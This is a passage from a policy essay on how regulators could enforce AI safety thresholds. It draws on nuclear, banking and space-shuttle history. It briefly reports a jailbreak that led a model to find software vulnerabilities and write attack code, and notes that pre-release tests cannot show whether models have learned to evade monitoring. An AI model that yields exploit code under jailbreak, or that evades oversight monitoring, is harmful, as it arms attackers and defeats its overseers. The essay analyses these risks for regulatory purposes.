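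The reliability of a flag also depends on how likely the model was to be over the threshold before it was tested. If the regulator tests only models that already have an even chance of being over, perhaps because an earlier version came close, a single flag is right 90 percent of the time. A severe sanction is therefore easier to justify when the regulator tests a few models that already look worrying than when it tests every model.

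A temporary halt lets the regulator act before it has the second result. Suppose a second test takes 14 days and a shutdown lasts 60. There are three ways to respond to the first flag:

- Shutting down every flagged model at once costs compliant developers 11,400 days of lost operation in total (190 models for 60 days each).
- Waiting for the second test cuts this to 1,140 days, but leaves 90 models that are over the limit running for another two weeks.
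- Halting all flagged models for the 14 days, then shutting down only those flagged twice, costs compliant developers 3,534 days and leaves none of the 90 running in the meantime.

A drawback of the halt is that nine models over the threshold would pass the second test and resume. The regulator could require a third test when the first two disagree and the possible harm is very large.

A second test would also reduce mistaken shutdowns. These cost Alder, the invented developer from the discussion of marginal deterrence, \$7 million on average even if it complied. If a shutdown required two independent flags, that average would fall to \$700,000, and Alder would again have a financial reason to comply.

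### Why harsher penalties need stronger proof

Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, showed that when guilt must be proved beyond reasonable doubt, the probability of conviction falls as the penalty rises, so maximum penalties for every offense may encourage crime. He concluded that penalties should rise with the severity of the offense. Economists had often assumed that a government could choose the size of a penalty and the chance of imposing it separately, and so could save money by checking rarely and imposing the maximum penalty on everyone it caught.

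*Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (Baumann and Friehe, 2015) explains why someone deciding a case demands more proof when the sanction is harsher and less when the offense is more harmful. A harsher sanction makes it worse to punish an innocent person, while a more harmful offense makes it worse to let a guilty one go.

A simple version uses $a$ for how bad it would be to sanction a compliant developer and $b$ for how bad it would be to let off one that is over the limit. An official should impose the sanction only if the probability $p$ that the developer is over satisfies

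$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

For a modest fine, $a$ might be a quarter of $b$. The official would then need 20 percent certainty, and one flag would be enough. If the sanction is a long shutdown and $a$ is nine times $b$, the official needs 90 percent certainty, and even two flags are not enough. A third independent flag would raise the probability to about 97 percent. But if the threshold guards against a pandemic, $b$ may be so large that a shutdown could be right on much weaker evidence. Andreoni's argument is therefore strongest against a shutdown-only rule that also covers minor exceedances.

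Real juries seem to behave roughly as he predicted. Anna Bindler and Randi Hjalmarsson's *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts* examines trials at London's Old Bailey between 1772 and 1871. When England abolished the death penalty for an offense, the chance of conviction rose by 22 percentage points, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018). It also rose by about 5 points when the American Revolution stopped England from shipping convicts to America. Conviction rates stayed higher after these changes.

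Baumann and Friehe's own experiment suggests otherwise. They put 504 people into groups of three, in which the first person could take points from the second. The third saw an imperfect clue about whether this had happened and could punish the first by deducting points, 10 in some groups and 20 in others. How often people punished depended on the quality of the clue but not on the size of the deduction. The deductions were worth only €4 or €8, so the result is weak evidence of how a judge would feel about closing a company's main product.

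The experiment found that potential takers responded to how likely they thought punishment was, but not to its size. If AI developers respond the same way, a regulator might gain more from a better test than from a larger sanction.

The law already deals with weaker evidence through lesser offenses. Teichman (2018) argues that legislators routinely create such offenses, which are easier to prove and carry lighter penalties. A fine for a late safety test, like Harrow's, could do the same for AI, because the regulator wouldn't have to prove that the model exceeded the threshold.

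### Who runs the test

A developer knows its model best and can test it earliest, but it has the most to lose from a bad result. An outside evaluator has less reason to want the model to pass, though the developer may control what the evaluator sees and publishes. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. Similar terms applied when METR evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

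METR says OpenAI's review didn't lead it to change any conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on private information, and METR warns the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. METR considers such arrangements a valuable way to try out third-party testing, but they seem a poor basis for a shutdown, which would need an evaluator free to report a bad result.

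Auditors paid by the developer have a reason to please it, and their job may also be narrow. Anthropic promised in its framework to have outside reviews roughly once a year, but Stelling and colleagues note that these covered only whether the company had followed its procedures. An auditor could correctly report that Harrow had run every scheduled test, yet never check whether the tests were any good.

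If a regulator assigned the auditors, as California's expert panel has suggested, they would still need access and enough expertise to spot a weak test. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, could see internal use, monitoring records and models the company never releases. METR argues that tests before a release can't show whether later models have learned to evade monitoring, because finding that out requires deep access to internal systems. Embedded evaluators may come to see the developer's staff as colleagues, but rotating the evaluators might reduce that risk.

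These roles can be combined. The developer could run the first test, and an assigned auditor could run the second with its own tasks, so that the two tests are less likely to share a flaw. An embedded evaluator could check that the tested model is the one the developer uses.

### Decision gates for different kinds of evidence

A regulator also needs to decide in advance which evidence leads to which response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out a series of gates for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. The series was not designed for shutdowns, but parts of it would apply to them.

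An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is within scope. The assessor then escalates three kinds of incident directly, even without confirmed harm: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control. For other incidents, the assessor asks whether several share a root cause, what harm they did and how severe it was, whether they could spread or do irreversible damage across borders, and whether a near miss revealed a wider weakness. The assessor then decides whether to escalate the case, send an alert or discard it.

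Gomez and colleagues tried the gates on ten incidents and escalated five, sent alerts for two and discarded three. They escalated a state-sponsored spying campaign that had used Anthropic's Claude Code. They sent an alert for a database that an AI agent platform had left exposed, because the exposure had done little harm but could have done much more. They discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a role.

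The direct route to escalation is the most useful part for thresholds. A developer can see its model help someone with a weapon but usually can't see what that person does next, so a rule that requires proof of harm may take effect too late. Gomez and colleagues find that the EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly require such proof. Under Gomez and colleagues' gates, Harrow's case would escalate as soon as a user got real help with a pathogen.

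The gate for shared causes would stop a company from treating repeated small failures as unrelated. EU rules already require financial firms to combine computer incidents with the same root cause. For harms that build up gradually, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal rise above a baseline, as banks do with fraud losses. An AI regulator could similarly track the share of dangerous requests that get past a filter.

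Ten incidents is a small sample, and other assessors might have sorted them differently. Two of the five escalated cases didn't reach the required severity in any single category of harm, so judgment probably did some of the work. A regulator could still adapt the idea to thresholds along these lines:

| What the regulator can show | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Records show a late or missing test | Warning or daily fine; training halts until the developer runs the test |
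| The developer cannot rule out that its model is over | Safeguards become due |
| One test flags the model and the safeguards are missing | Temporary halt until a second, independent test |
| Two independent tests flag it and the safeguards are missing | Shutdown until the safeguards work |
| The developer also knew and went ahead | A separate fine, which continues to apply after the repair |
| The model is giving real help with a weapon | Immediate stop to the affected function, or to the service if that isn't possible |

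## Whether a regulator would carry out a shutdown

A regulator with good evidence and clear legal power to order a shutdown may still decide not to. Shutting down a service that millions of people rely on itself causes harm, and the officials who order it will be blamed for that harm. A developer that expects the regulator to back down has little reason to fear a shutdown.

### When stopping costs more than it saves

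Suppose a developer has exceeded a threshold, and letting it continue carries a 1 percent chance of \$100 billion in harm, an expected loss of \$1 billion. If a shutdown would cost the public \$2 billion in lost work and interrupted services, a regulator that compares only these two figures will not order one. The developer can make the same calculation in advance, expect no shutdown, and ignore the threshold.

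Let $q$ be the chance of harm, $H$ its size and $K$ what the shutdown costs the public. The regulator will carry out the shutdown only if

$$qH > K.$$

In this example, the chance of harm would have to be above 2 percent.

Economists call this a time-inconsistency problem. Before anyone exceeds the threshold, the regulator wants to threaten a shutdown, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Afterwards, it would rather not follow through. The comparison also leaves out what other developers learn when the regulator backs down. If this one shutdown would prevent two later exceedances that are just as dangerous, it saves \$3 billion at a cost of \$2 billion. But officials get little credit for accidents that never happen, and they would have to answer for the outage immediately.

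A developer can also raise $K$, which is higher for a model that hospitals and banks have built into their systems than for one with few users. A developer that expects trouble therefore has a reason to release its model quickly and widely.

A threat of shutdown can still deter a developer when it isn't certain to be carried out. The developer that earns \$178 million a day would gain \$267 million by releasing a model 30 days early, while a 60-day shutdown of its whole service would cost it about \$10.7 billion in revenue. If it sees a 1 in 20 chance that the regulator will carry out the shutdown, it expects to lose \$534 million and should wait, but at a 1 in 50 chance the expected loss is only \$214 million, so it releases the model early.

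### The order that would have stopped Davis-Besse

In November 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, then dropped it. Investigators later reconstructed the decision almost day by day.

The reactor vessel at Davis-Besse had a carbon steel lid about 6 inches thick, with tubes called nozzles passing through it. The cooling water contained boric acid, which corrodes carbon steel, so the lid had a thin stainless steel lining on the inside. In early 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of its nozzles. If such a crack went all the way around, the pressure could blow the nozzle out and the reactor would start losing cooling water.

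That August, the NRC asked the operators of all 69 reactors of this type about their nozzles. It wanted the operators of the 12 reactors most at risk to shut down and inspect the nozzles by 31 December, or explain why they could safely wait. The NRC chose the date mainly to give plants time to book scarce equipment and specialists. In Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002), an NRC official insists that the date was never a regulatory requirement.

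By mid-November the NRC had given one of the 12 plants a 19-day extension, and Davis-Besse was the only other holdout. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refueling stop on 30 March 2002. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles, and three had the more dangerous kind of crack. FirstEnergy sent photographs of the Davis-Besse reactor's lid from earlier inspections, but they were too poor to prove anything.

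On 21 November the NRC's commissioners received a draft order that required Davis-Besse to shut down by the end of the year. The reactor could restart once an inspection had shown that the nozzles were sound. The agency's lawyers had no objection. Six days later a senior NRC manager phoned the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear company, told him about the order and asked whether he could offer anything to avoid it. FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February, run it 7°F cooler until then, have a dedicated operator ready to respond to an accident, and take some smaller measures.

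The NRC's inspector general described what happened next in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). Between 12 and 16 staff met to discuss the offer. They first voted on whether to accept it or issue the order, and three people wanted the order. The manager running the meeting then asked the narrower question of whether anyone thought a nozzle would fail, or some other serious event would happen, before 16 February. Nobody did. The director responsible dropped the order the next day, although his staff noted that the plant did not explicitly meet four of the five safety principles they were using.

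The second question effectively reversed the burden of proof. The draft order would have kept the reactor closed until FirstEnergy showed it was safe, but in the second vote, staff who wanted to stop the reactor had to believe an accident was likely within weeks.

Officials were also reluctant to act without proof of a leak. The plant's license allowed no leakage through the reactor's pressure barrier, but nobody could confirm a leak without shutting the plant down to look. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by Congress's audit office, calls this a Catch-22. The inspector general thought the NRC was demanding absolute proof when a lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe was enough to act. One senior official told him that the agency tried to position itself for a "guaranteed win" in court. The worry about court turned out to be unnecessary. FirstEnergy's nuclear president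 said he had told the NRC that he would close the plant voluntarily if its experts remained unconvinced, and that a phone call would be enough.

The NRC's risk estimate shows how the comparison of $qH$ with $K$ can go wrong. The agency put the chance of a nozzle failure at about 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that a failure would damage the core at about 1 in 370. Multiplied together, these added about 1 in 18,500 per year to the plant's core damage frequency, over five times the increase at which the NRC would normally refuse a license change. GAO reports that the NRC calculated an added chance of core damage of about 1 in 200,000 for the seven-week delay. Even if core damage had cost \$100 billion, the expected loss would have been \$500,000, while seven weeks of electricity from a reactor of this size would be worth about \$40 million at the illustrative price used earlier. On those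 figures, stopping the plant would almost never make sense.

But the estimate left out corrosion of the reactor's lid, which was the greater danger. FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February as agreed and found 24 cracks in five nozzles, no worse than the NRC had expected. During repairs in March, workers found a hole in the lid the size of a pineapple. Acid leaking through the cracks had eaten through the lid's 6 inches of carbon steel, probably over several years. Only the stainless steel lining, less than a third of an inch thick and never designed to hold pressure, still kept the cooling water in. It had started to bulge and showed signs of cracking.

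The inspector general concluded that the delay "was driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, NRC chairman Meserve (2003) rejected this on behalf of all the commissioners and said that safety came first. He argued that the August request had always let operators justify a later date, that the cracks were as the staff had predicted, and that it was unfair to judge the staff by corrosion nobody knew about. But he accepted that the staff should have written down their reasons. The NRC took a year to produce those reasons, and GAO found no records that could settle the question of motive.

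Meserve is right that the staff could not be expected to know about the hole. But a plant that stops for one suspected fault often gets inspected for others, and a regulator that waits until it has identified the exact danger loses the chance to find them. The NRC also accepted weak measures in exchange for the delay. One NRC official described them as "window dressing", and the dedicated operator turned out to have other duties.

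The threat had some effect. By 1 November, 10 of the 12 plants had inspected or agreed to do so by the deadline. At Davis-Besse, the draft order led FirstEnergy to inspect 42 days earlier than it had planned. That was about half of what the NRC had asked for, so the hole was found about six weeks later than the order would have required.

Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. The NRC let it restart in March 2004, on condition that outsiders assess its safety culture every year for five years. In April 2005 the agency proposed a fine of \$5.45 million, its largest at the time. The outage had cost FirstEnergy roughly \$600 million in repairs and replacement power, so the fine added less than 1 percent. In January 2006 the company admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing for the delay, and agreed to pay \$28 million to avoid prosecution.

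### Rules that make regulators close failing banks

Lawmakers can make the threat of a shutdown credible by giving officials less choice about carrying it out. Congress did this for banks in 1991, after regulators had kept insolvent savings and loan associations open for much of the 1980s.

American savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, held old mortgages that paid low fixed rates. When interest rates rose around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than they earned, and many became insolvent. The government had insured the deposits and didn't have the money to close all the insolvent thrifts. Regulators hoped that rates would fall before they had to close them, so they cut the capital requirement from 5 percent to 3 percent and accepted generous accounting. Letting a failing institution carry on like this is called forbearance.

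Forbearance is dangerous because the owners of an insolvent lender have nothing left to lose. Suppose a thrift owes depositors \$100 million but has only \$95 million in assets. Closing it today costs the insurer \$5 million and leaves the owners with nothing. If it stays open, it can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining \$20 million or losing \$30 million. The owners have \$15 million if the gamble succeeds, and the insurer must pay \$35 million if it fails.

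| | Close now | Stay open and gamble (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Owners receive | \$0 | \$7.5 million |
| Insurer pays | \$5 million | \$17.5 million |

The owners want to take the gamble even though it loses money on average. An AI developer that expects to go bankrupt unless its next model succeeds is in a similar position.

Politics made closures harder too. In 1987, after five senators had met with regulators about Lincoln Savings in California, examiners wanted to seize it. The government didn't take it over until 1989, and its failure cost about \$3 billion. More than 1,000 thrifts failed between 1986 and 1995, costing around \$153 billion in total, most of it paid by taxpayers. Some weak thrifts recovered when rates fell, so waiting wasn't always a mistake, but regulators were poor at telling which thrifts would recover.

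The 1991 law introduced prompt corrective action, under which a bank's capital determines what regulators must do. The rules use several capital ratios. The table shows the current limits for the simplest, capital as a share of total assets.

| Category | Capital | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | No restrictions |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% to 5% | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
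| Undercapitalized | 3% to 4% | The bank must file a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Over 2% to 3% | The regulator must go further, for example by ordering a sale of shares or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | 2% or less | The regulator must normally take the bank over within 90 days |

This is a graduated regime in which the last step is close to automatic. Closing a bank while it still has some capital should, in theory, leave enough to repay everyone. A regulator can postpone the takeover only if it documents why another course would be better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures the deposits, agrees. That decision expires after 90 days. After about a year, the bank must close unless it meets strict conditions for staying open. If a failure costs the insurance fund a lot, the regulator's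 inspector general must publicly explain what went wrong.

The results after 2007 were disappointing. More than 300 banks had failed by mid-2011, costing the insurance fund almost \$60 billion. Congress's auditors reported that June that every bank that failed after going through prompt corrective action for low capital had caused a loss. These losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as those from failed banks that had never gone through it. Economists at the Federal Reserve later compared these failures with those of the late 1980s and found no sign that the rule had reduced the loss per failed bank.

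Part of the problem was that regulators still waited to close failing banks. In a 2017 study, the economists Rebel Cole and Lawrence White estimated that earlier closures would have saved about \$18.5 billion, or 37 percent of what the failures cost the FDIC. The rule also relied on reported capital, which often falls only after a bank's loans have gone bad, so a bank could be insolvent in practice before it reached the 2 percent line. The auditors recommended that regulators consider adding earlier triggers that did not depend on capital.

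The rule had little effect on the bank failures of 2023. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalized when it failed that March, as did Signature Bank two days later and First Republic in May. Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses were almost as large as its capital, but accounting rules let it leave most of them out of that figure. Depositors withdrew \$42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. They had known about many of its weaknesses, and it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, but none of those findings forced anyone to act.

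An automatic rule for AI could fail in the same way if it depended on a capability score that lagged behind the model's real abilities. A rule triggered by missing safeguards would work better. If a filter failed its test and the developer didn't fix it within, say, 14 days, the regulator would have to stop the service, or get a second agency to agree to a delay and publish its reasons for waiting. Such a rule might have made it harder for the NRC to drop the Davis-Besse order, because the NRC would have needed a written analysis in November 2001 and didn't have one.

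### The eighteen-day suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed it was willing to have a leading AI model switched off. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for cyberdefense. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak that led Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack.

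The export control directive of 12 June barred even Anthropic's own foreign staff from using the two models. The Commerce Department imposed the controls, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, presumably under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under Commerce's rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to turn both models off for everyone.

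On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos again. In a letter that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that negotiations had brought "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks and computing power for officials' research (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Nobody had published a condition for ending the suspension, so outsiders couldn't know whether the classifier alone would have been enough. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week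 government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

No published threshold seems to have played a part. Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. It also says that every other model it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in making the finding look minor, but it named the models, so others could check. On this evidence, Fable would have been under a threshold that required the jailbreak to give users an ability they couldn't get elsewhere.

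Anthropic has since proposed a scale that could fill the gap. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. A regulator could set a published threshold on this scale, but the companies drafting the scale would then be helping to decide when their own models are shut down.

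The suspension is weak evidence that officials would enforce a safety threshold against a model people depend on. Fable was three days old, and Anthropic moved users to its older Claude Opus 4.8, so $K$ was probably small. An order with no published trigger is also a poor deterrent, because other developers can't tell what to avoid.

### Users, China and the courts

Even this short stop affected people abroad. AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the stop had affected customers in both countries and raised the question of technological sovereignty, meaning how far a country can rely on technology that another government controls. The article also reports Anthropic's objection that applying the same standard to everyone could halt every new release in the industry.

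A shutdown would be hardest to carry out if many models shared the same flaw. After the discovery of serious corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the US Energy Department feared that similar corrosion at other plants would keep some of them shut for more than a year. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the energy undersecretary, Robert Card, on the prospect of losing half the nuclear fleet for six months: "It can't be done." If several leading AI services had the same broken safeguard, a regulator might also conclude that it couldn't shut them all down.

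Regulators can prepare for this by reducing what a shutdown would cost the public. They could require developers to keep an older, safer model ready to take over, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8. They could also require hospitals or banks to have a plan for losing their main AI supplier. In the example at the start of this section, a backup that cut the public cost from \$2 billion to \$500 million would make the shutdown worthwhile at the same 1 percent risk.

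Rivalry with China gives officials another reason not to order a shutdown, since a stop in the United States might let Chinese developers catch up. The strength of this reason depends on what they stop and for how long. If the American lead is six months, a complete 18-day halt would use up about a tenth of it. Suspending only a public service would use up less, because the developer could continue its research. An indefinite halt to training could use up the whole lead.

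A shutdown also protects people less when a foreign model has the same dangerous ability. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the models that could reproduce Fable's attack code, so taking Fable offline did little to keep that ability from attackers. But if an American model can do something dangerous that no Chinese model can, keeping it off the market denies that ability to everyone else, and rivalry with China becomes a reason to shut it down.

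The prospect of litigation can make a threatened shutdown less credible. NRC officials worried about litigation over Davis-Besse even though FirstEnergy had offered to close the plant voluntarily. Supreme Beef, a meat processor, got a judge to block its closure on the day it was due. Commerce faced less legal risk in June because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual court review of agency decisions. This helps explain how it could act on a letter that gave no details.

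Removing court review altogether would make the threat of a shutdown more credible, but developers would lose an important protection against mistaken orders. Banking law offers a compromise. A bank's owners can sue after regulators take it over, but the takeover generally stays in force while the case continues. An AI law could keep a shutdown in force in the same way, as California's recommended emergency order would, and require a hearing within days so that a developer wrongly stopped would not have to wait long.

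### Whether partial stops are more credible

A regulator may be more willing to shut down part of a service than all of it. Suppose the regulator in the opening example can block one dangerous function, and that doing so costs the public \$200 million and removes 80 percent of the risk.

| | Expected harm avoided | Cost to the public | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | \$1 billion | \$2 billion | −\$1 billion |
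| Partial stop that removes 80% of the risk | \$800 million | \$200 million | \$600 million |
| Partial stop that removes 10% of the risk | \$100 million | \$200 million | −\$100 million |

The regulator would carry out the first partial stop, and a developer that knows this has to take the threat seriously. The developer might still exceed the threshold if it would gain more than it would lose by having one function stopped, so the regulator may need to add a fine.

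Partial stops are already in use. Mythos came back for selected organizations before Fable returned for everyone. Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic's new classifier is narrower still because it blocks one kind of request, though Anthropic acknowledges that it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

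The last row of the table describes the main danger. A developer facing a full shutdown will offer milder measures and has reason to exaggerate what they achieve, as FirstEnergy did when it offered to run its reactor slightly cooler and assign a dedicated operator. A regulator in a hurry to avoid a full shutdown may not check such claims closely. It should test a partial measure before relying on it. If there is no time to test first, it should impose the measure and set a date for a full shutdown unless the measure passes the test by then.

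Some risks are hard to isolate by restricting only part of a model's use. Harrow, the invented developer with the broken pathogen filter, could offer to block all biology questions, but it would need a filter to recognize them, and its last one didn't work. Limiting the model to vetted laboratories would be safer because it wouldn't depend on recognizing dangerous questions. But it would also cut off nearly all of Harrow's paying customers, so Harrow would fight it almost as hard as it would fight a full shutdown.

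## How tolerance for exceedance grows

When a regulator lets one exceedance pass and nothing goes wrong, the next is easier to let pass. After a few years, a company and its regulator may both accept conduct that neither would have allowed at the start.

Tolerance for exceedance can grow in three ways. The company's staff may come to see exceedances as normal. The regulator may keep recording them but stop acting on them. Or whoever sets the limit may loosen it, so that the same conduct no longer counts as an exceedance.

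### Telling drift from learning

Relaxing a limit is sometimes justified, because the original may have been too strict. US rules once kept most twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport in case an engine failed. The FAA extended this to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. To qualify for 180 minutes, an engine type could shut down in flight no more than about once in 50,000 hours, and the FAA could withdraw its approval if the rate rose. The agency had said in advance what evidence it needed, and it measured engine shutdowns, the failure that could cause an accident.

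A run of good luck is much weaker evidence. NASA flew the space shuttle 24 times before it lost Challenger in January 1986. If each flight has a chance $p$ of disaster, the chance of $n$ safe flights in a row is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. At that rate, it had a 70 percent chance of completing the first 24 flights safely. Even with a loss rate of 1 in 10, the chance would have been 8 percent. NASA could therefore learn very little from 24 safe landings about whether the shuttle was safe.

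Drift is the more likely explanation when the main argument for accepting more exceedance is that nothing has gone wrong yet, or when the limit only moves in the direction that suits the people moving it.

### O-ring damage before Challenger

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The designers expected hot gas would never touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later traced how NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, came to accept more and more damage to the rings.

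| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas erodes a ring in flight for the first time, by 0.053 inches | Nobody raises it at the review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | Managers accept that the second ring may not work as a backup | In March 1983 NASA waives its rule requiring a backup |
| February 1984 | Gas erodes rings in two joints | Engineers accept up to 0.090 inches of erosion, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing sealed in the laboratory |
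| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, gas gets past the first ring in two of the joints between segments | Thiokol calls the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable" |
| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the first ring erodes by 0.171 inches and never seals; the second erodes too | NASA imposes a launch constraint in July, then waives it for six launches in a row |
| January 1986 | Challenger launches with its joints at about 31°F | A joint fails and all seven astronauts die |

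NASA (2021) observes in a training presentation that engineers accepted each worse result and then used it to define normal performance. Small steps add up quickly when people compare each result only with the last one. Suppose Harrow, the invented AI developer, has a filter that lets through 1 percent of dangerous requests, and its staff accept any new version that is at most 20 percent worse than the last. After ten new versions, the filter could let through 6.2 percent. None of the ten decisions would have looked reckless, but comparing the latest version with the first would have revealed the problem.

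The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Repeated departures from a safety norm come to seem normal because no disaster follows. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why engineers didn't recognize the warnings at the time. A flight with joint damage was often followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some of the worst damage occurred in circumstances so unusual that engineers didn't expect them to recur. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed to show the joints were behaving as predicted.

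Nobody had to hide the O-ring erosion for tolerance of it to grow. People throughout NASA knew about it, but senior reviewers relied on the booster team's own analysis of how serious it was. NASA stopped flights for problems it recognized as clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

The evidence against a cold launch was stronger than the managers realized. The night before the launch, they looked at the temperatures of the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. They left out the undamaged flights. The commission counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was

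$$\frac{7 \times 6 \times 5 \times 4}{24 \times 23 \times 22 \times 21} \approx 0.3\%.$$

Thiokol's engineers argued against launching. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) says that schedule pressure had reversed the burden of proof, so the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe. The NRC reversed the burden of proof in much the same way over the Davis-Besse reactor.

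Vaughan's account gives reason to doubt that a severe sanction would prevent drift. A threatened penalty has much less effect on people who sincerely believe they are within a limit than on people who know they are exceeding it and weigh the consequences. The presidential commission took a harsher view and thought NASA had accepted growing risks apparently because it "got away with it last time", but even that describes people who had stopped expecting an accident.

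We should be careful about generalizing from Challenger. Researchers mostly study drift after disasters, when there is an investigation to read, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their cases how often drift ends in disaster.

### Why work moves towards the limit

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, proposed a general explanation in 1997. He pictured an organization's daily work as moving within three boundaries. Beyond the first the organization goes broke, beyond the second its staff have more work than they can manage, and beyond the third it has an accident. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures move the work towards the accident boundary.

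The first two boundaries are easy to notice, since a company sees its accounts every month and workers know when they are tired. The accident boundary may be invisible until someone crosses it. Backup systems can hide it further, because removing one layer of protection usually has no immediate effect. Several teams may each use up some of the safety margin while assuming the others have not.

Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could push work back from the boundary, but only while they lasted. He preferred to make the boundary visible and train people to work near it. His model describes the pressures on an organization but doesn't estimate how fast it will move toward the boundary, so it's hard to test directly. The model suggests that a published threshold can help by making the boundary easier to see, provided someone regularly measures how close the work is to it.

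The experiments in Dillon and Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) test one part of this explanation. Students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which luck had prevented a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

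In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to make decisions about a Mars rover whose wheels might fail. In one experiment, everyone saw data on failures, but only the near-miss group also read a paragraph about earlier close calls. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, though they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Asking engineers to estimate that probability may therefore not reveal that they have become complacent.

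These decisions were simulated, and the effect isn't inevitable. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they thought of a near miss as a disaster that hadn't happened, and more precautions when they thought of it as one that almost had. Describing the same flight as "the backup ring held" or "the first ring failed" can therefore lead to different decisions.

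### When the regulator stops enforcing

The NRC has a formal way to tolerate an exceedance. If an operator has 72 hours to repair a reactor's generator and needs a little longer, it can ask for a notice of enforcement discretion, in which the NRC agrees not to enforce the deadline for a short, stated period. The enforcement policy that Wright approved in draft allows operation to continue despite a violation that isn't significant in terms of risk and poses no undue danger to the public.

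Letting a reactor run for another day during repairs can be sensible, because shutting it down puts some stress on it and may be riskier. The NRC's guidance has also limited the added chance of core damage to about 1 in 2 million per notice of enforcement discretion.

A limit on each notice doesn't limit the total, however. If running without the generator raises the core damage frequency by 1 in 20,000 per year, three extra days add

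$$\frac{1}{20{,}000} \times \frac{3}{365} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{-7},$$

which is within the limit. Three such notices in a year would add about 1.2 in a million, enough for a white finding if inspectors treated the three as a single lapse. The NRC lists the notices on its website, so outsiders can at least see whether a plant or the whole industry is asking for more of them.

The FAA's tolerance grew through delegation. The agency has long let manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf, since it could never employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX (32 percent) to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87 percent).

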